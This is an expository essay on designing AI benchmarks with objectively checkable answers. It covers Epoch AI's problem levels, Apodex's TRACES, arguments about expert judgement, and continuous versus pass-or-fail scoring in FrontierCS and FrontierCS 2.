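In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Dan Romik, one of the board's three mathematicians, uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis. A disproof could qualify for the benchmark because a program could check a single counterexample, but a proof could not qualify. Alpöge's November 2026 proof, one of the year's most important results, therefore could not have solved a problem in this set. Romik had expected AI breakthroughs to consist mostly of counterexamples and rare objects for at least another year.

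People have to decide whether a problem matters, even when a program can check the solution. Epoch AI sorts its problems into four levels, which it defines largely by who would care about a solution.

| Level | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | It would connect to broader questions, but no large research programme treats the problem as a priority |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy to produce work of this standard regularly, though few people outside the subfield would engage with it |
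| Major Advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be among the year's best results |

The levels are predictions of how other mathematicians will react, so they can be wrong. When several levels seemed reasonable, Epoch AI chose the lowest to avoid downgrading a problem after someone solved it. Even so, it later judged the first problem solved by AI too minor to keep.

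The board members also differ in taste. Thomas Bloom expects every mathematician to wonder why some of the problems are there, and thinks that at best each problem will interest somebody. Daniel Litt does not care for some of the problems but defers to the specialists.

They also differ on how much a solution would prove. Romik thinks any success by an AI would credibly demonstrate reasoning comparable to a professional mathematician's. Litt is more cautious, especially about problems that require beating a record, because a model might only have applied known ideas with more computing power. He thinks human review will still be essential. Bloom likewise wants readers to consider whether the methods are new and useful elsewhere, not just how many problems were solved. Litt and Bloom have the stronger case, since a verifier accepts a better record whether it came from a new idea or a longer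 search.

### Whether to accept questions that only experts can judge

The AI developer Apodex tried to find objective problems outside mathematics. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten researchers surveyed 561 industries, collected 423 valuable problems and chose 20 for the first release of a benchmark called TRACES. They rejected any problem if only "unstructured expert judgment" could determine whether it had been solved. Experts can help mark a solution, but others must be able to inspect the evidence and challenge the verdict. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, as long as people could recognise it objectively once it appeared.

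One problem concerns Parkinson's disease. The AI system receives data on which genes help diseased neurons to survive and which harm them, and it has to rank existing compounds by how well they might protect the cells. The organisers fix the scoring method in advance and reveal sealed test data only after the system submits its ranking. The best candidates are then tested on cells in a laboratory, so those results do not exist when the system answers.

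An experiment can therefore supply an answer key after the test has begun. This extends objective marking to medicine and engineering, but the results may take months or years and may measure only a proxy for what people care about. For example, a compound that protects cells in a dish may not help a patient. Wang, Feng and colleagues accept that many of their checks are proxies.

Apodex also requires each problem to have a plausible beneficiary or buyer, on the view that a problem nobody would pay to solve is more likely to be an academic exercise. Most of the conjectures in OEIS Open would probably fail this test, as would the question about prime ideals, despite its 873 votes. Apodex's method covers practical subjects that UQ mostly lost, but excludes much of what UQ kept. Its first release is also biased toward building language models, the subject of two of the five groups of problems.

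In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) give a reason to be wary of excluding expert judgement. As models learn to answer the easier questions, only the hardest ones still separate the leading models. Esposito and Zhang argue that these questions tend to depend on knowledge that nobody can fully write down as rules, such as how to apply a legal doctrine to facts with no direct precedent or diagnose an unusual illness from conflicting tests. Experts may disagree about the answers, and several may have to deliberate before they can defend one. A test of agreement like GPQA's would remove many of these questions.

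The evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. The study compared what more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists earned there with what they earned in their main jobs. The pay premium over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

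This suggests that people who can do such work are scarce, but not that the hardest questions must lack objective answers. The connection between difficulty and the lack of an objective answer comes partly from how difficulty is measured. A task counts as harder if its quality scores vary more, and they can vary because reviewers disagree about what a good answer is. Mathematics also has clear counterexamples. For example, a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows was extremely hard to find, but a short program can check it.

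The argument is more convincing for law and medicine, where a benchmark limited to undisputed answers would miss much of what professionals do. A benchmark builder could adapt Apodex's approach by asking how a court will rule in a pending case, then using the ruling as the correct answer. But a model could reason well and still predict the wrong outcome, so the score would measure forecasting more than legal skill.

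### Scoring how good a solution is

Some problems have no known best answer, but a program can still measure which of two answers is better. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 156 such problems in computer science. The model writes a program, and an evaluator runs it and scores the result without using a language model as a judge.

One problem is to write a program that packs irregular blocks into the smallest possible grid. Nobody knows the best packing, but the evaluator can check that no blocks overlap and calculate how much of the grid they fill. A human expert's program filled 87% of the grid and GPT-5's filled 47%. The evaluator can also generate new sets of blocks, so a model can't succeed by memorising old ones.

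Continuous scores measure progress that falls short of a pass mark. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the HorizonMath paper, cites FrontierCS as an inspiration, but HorizonMath's record problems are pass or fail. In the problem about differences between whole numbers, where the record is 112, a model that reaches 113 fails just like one that reaches 500. A continuous score would distinguish the two, so it could rank models that had not solved anything.

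The score then depends on a scale that people have to choose. FrontierCS measures solutions against a trivial baseline and a strong human solution. Suppose the packing problem gave 0 points for the baseline, 100 for the human's 87%, and points in proportion between them. If the baseline filled 30% of the grid, GPT-5's 47% would earn about 30 points. If the baseline filled 45%, the same packing would earn only about 5. An average over many problems combines many such choices, and a ten-point gain can represent different amounts of improvement on different problems.

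The way problems were selected also weakens the comparison with people. Mang, Chai and colleagues report that models remain far behind human experts, but for the 107 problems adapted from programming contests, reviewers had to confirm that the human solution was significantly better than the best model's. This requirement made the reported gap very likely on these problems, at least for models similar to those the reviewers had used.

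*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the successor benchmark, reports continuous scores but uses the pass rate as its main measure. Each task gives an AI agent published research software with the code for the paper's main contribution deleted, and the agent has to write something better. A run passes only if it beats the original code on every measure and every test case, except that on measures such as image quality it may fall short by a small margin. In a task about generating video, the new code has to be at least 4% faster without noticeably reducing picture quality. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 58% of the 48 tasks, and 16 of the tasks were not passed by any agent.

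Pass-or-fail marking and overall scores often give different results. Most runs with a higher overall score than the authors' code still failed, because they fell short on at least one measure or test case. Some runs passed with an overall score no higher than that of the authors' code. Pass-or-fail marking prevents a large gain in speed from hiding a loss of quality, but it gives a tiny improvement the same credit as a major one.

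Neither method identified what Mang, Zheng and colleagues considered the best idea in one of the tasks. The task concerned software that lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. In the original version, each reply includes a correction value for every group of entries. The user needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal their previous lookup. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all the values with two checksums, from which the user can work out the one they need. This made the replies much smaller without weakening privacy. Most agents passed the task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher than Muse Wonder even though it shrank the replies far less. The researchers found the checksum idea only by reading the code.
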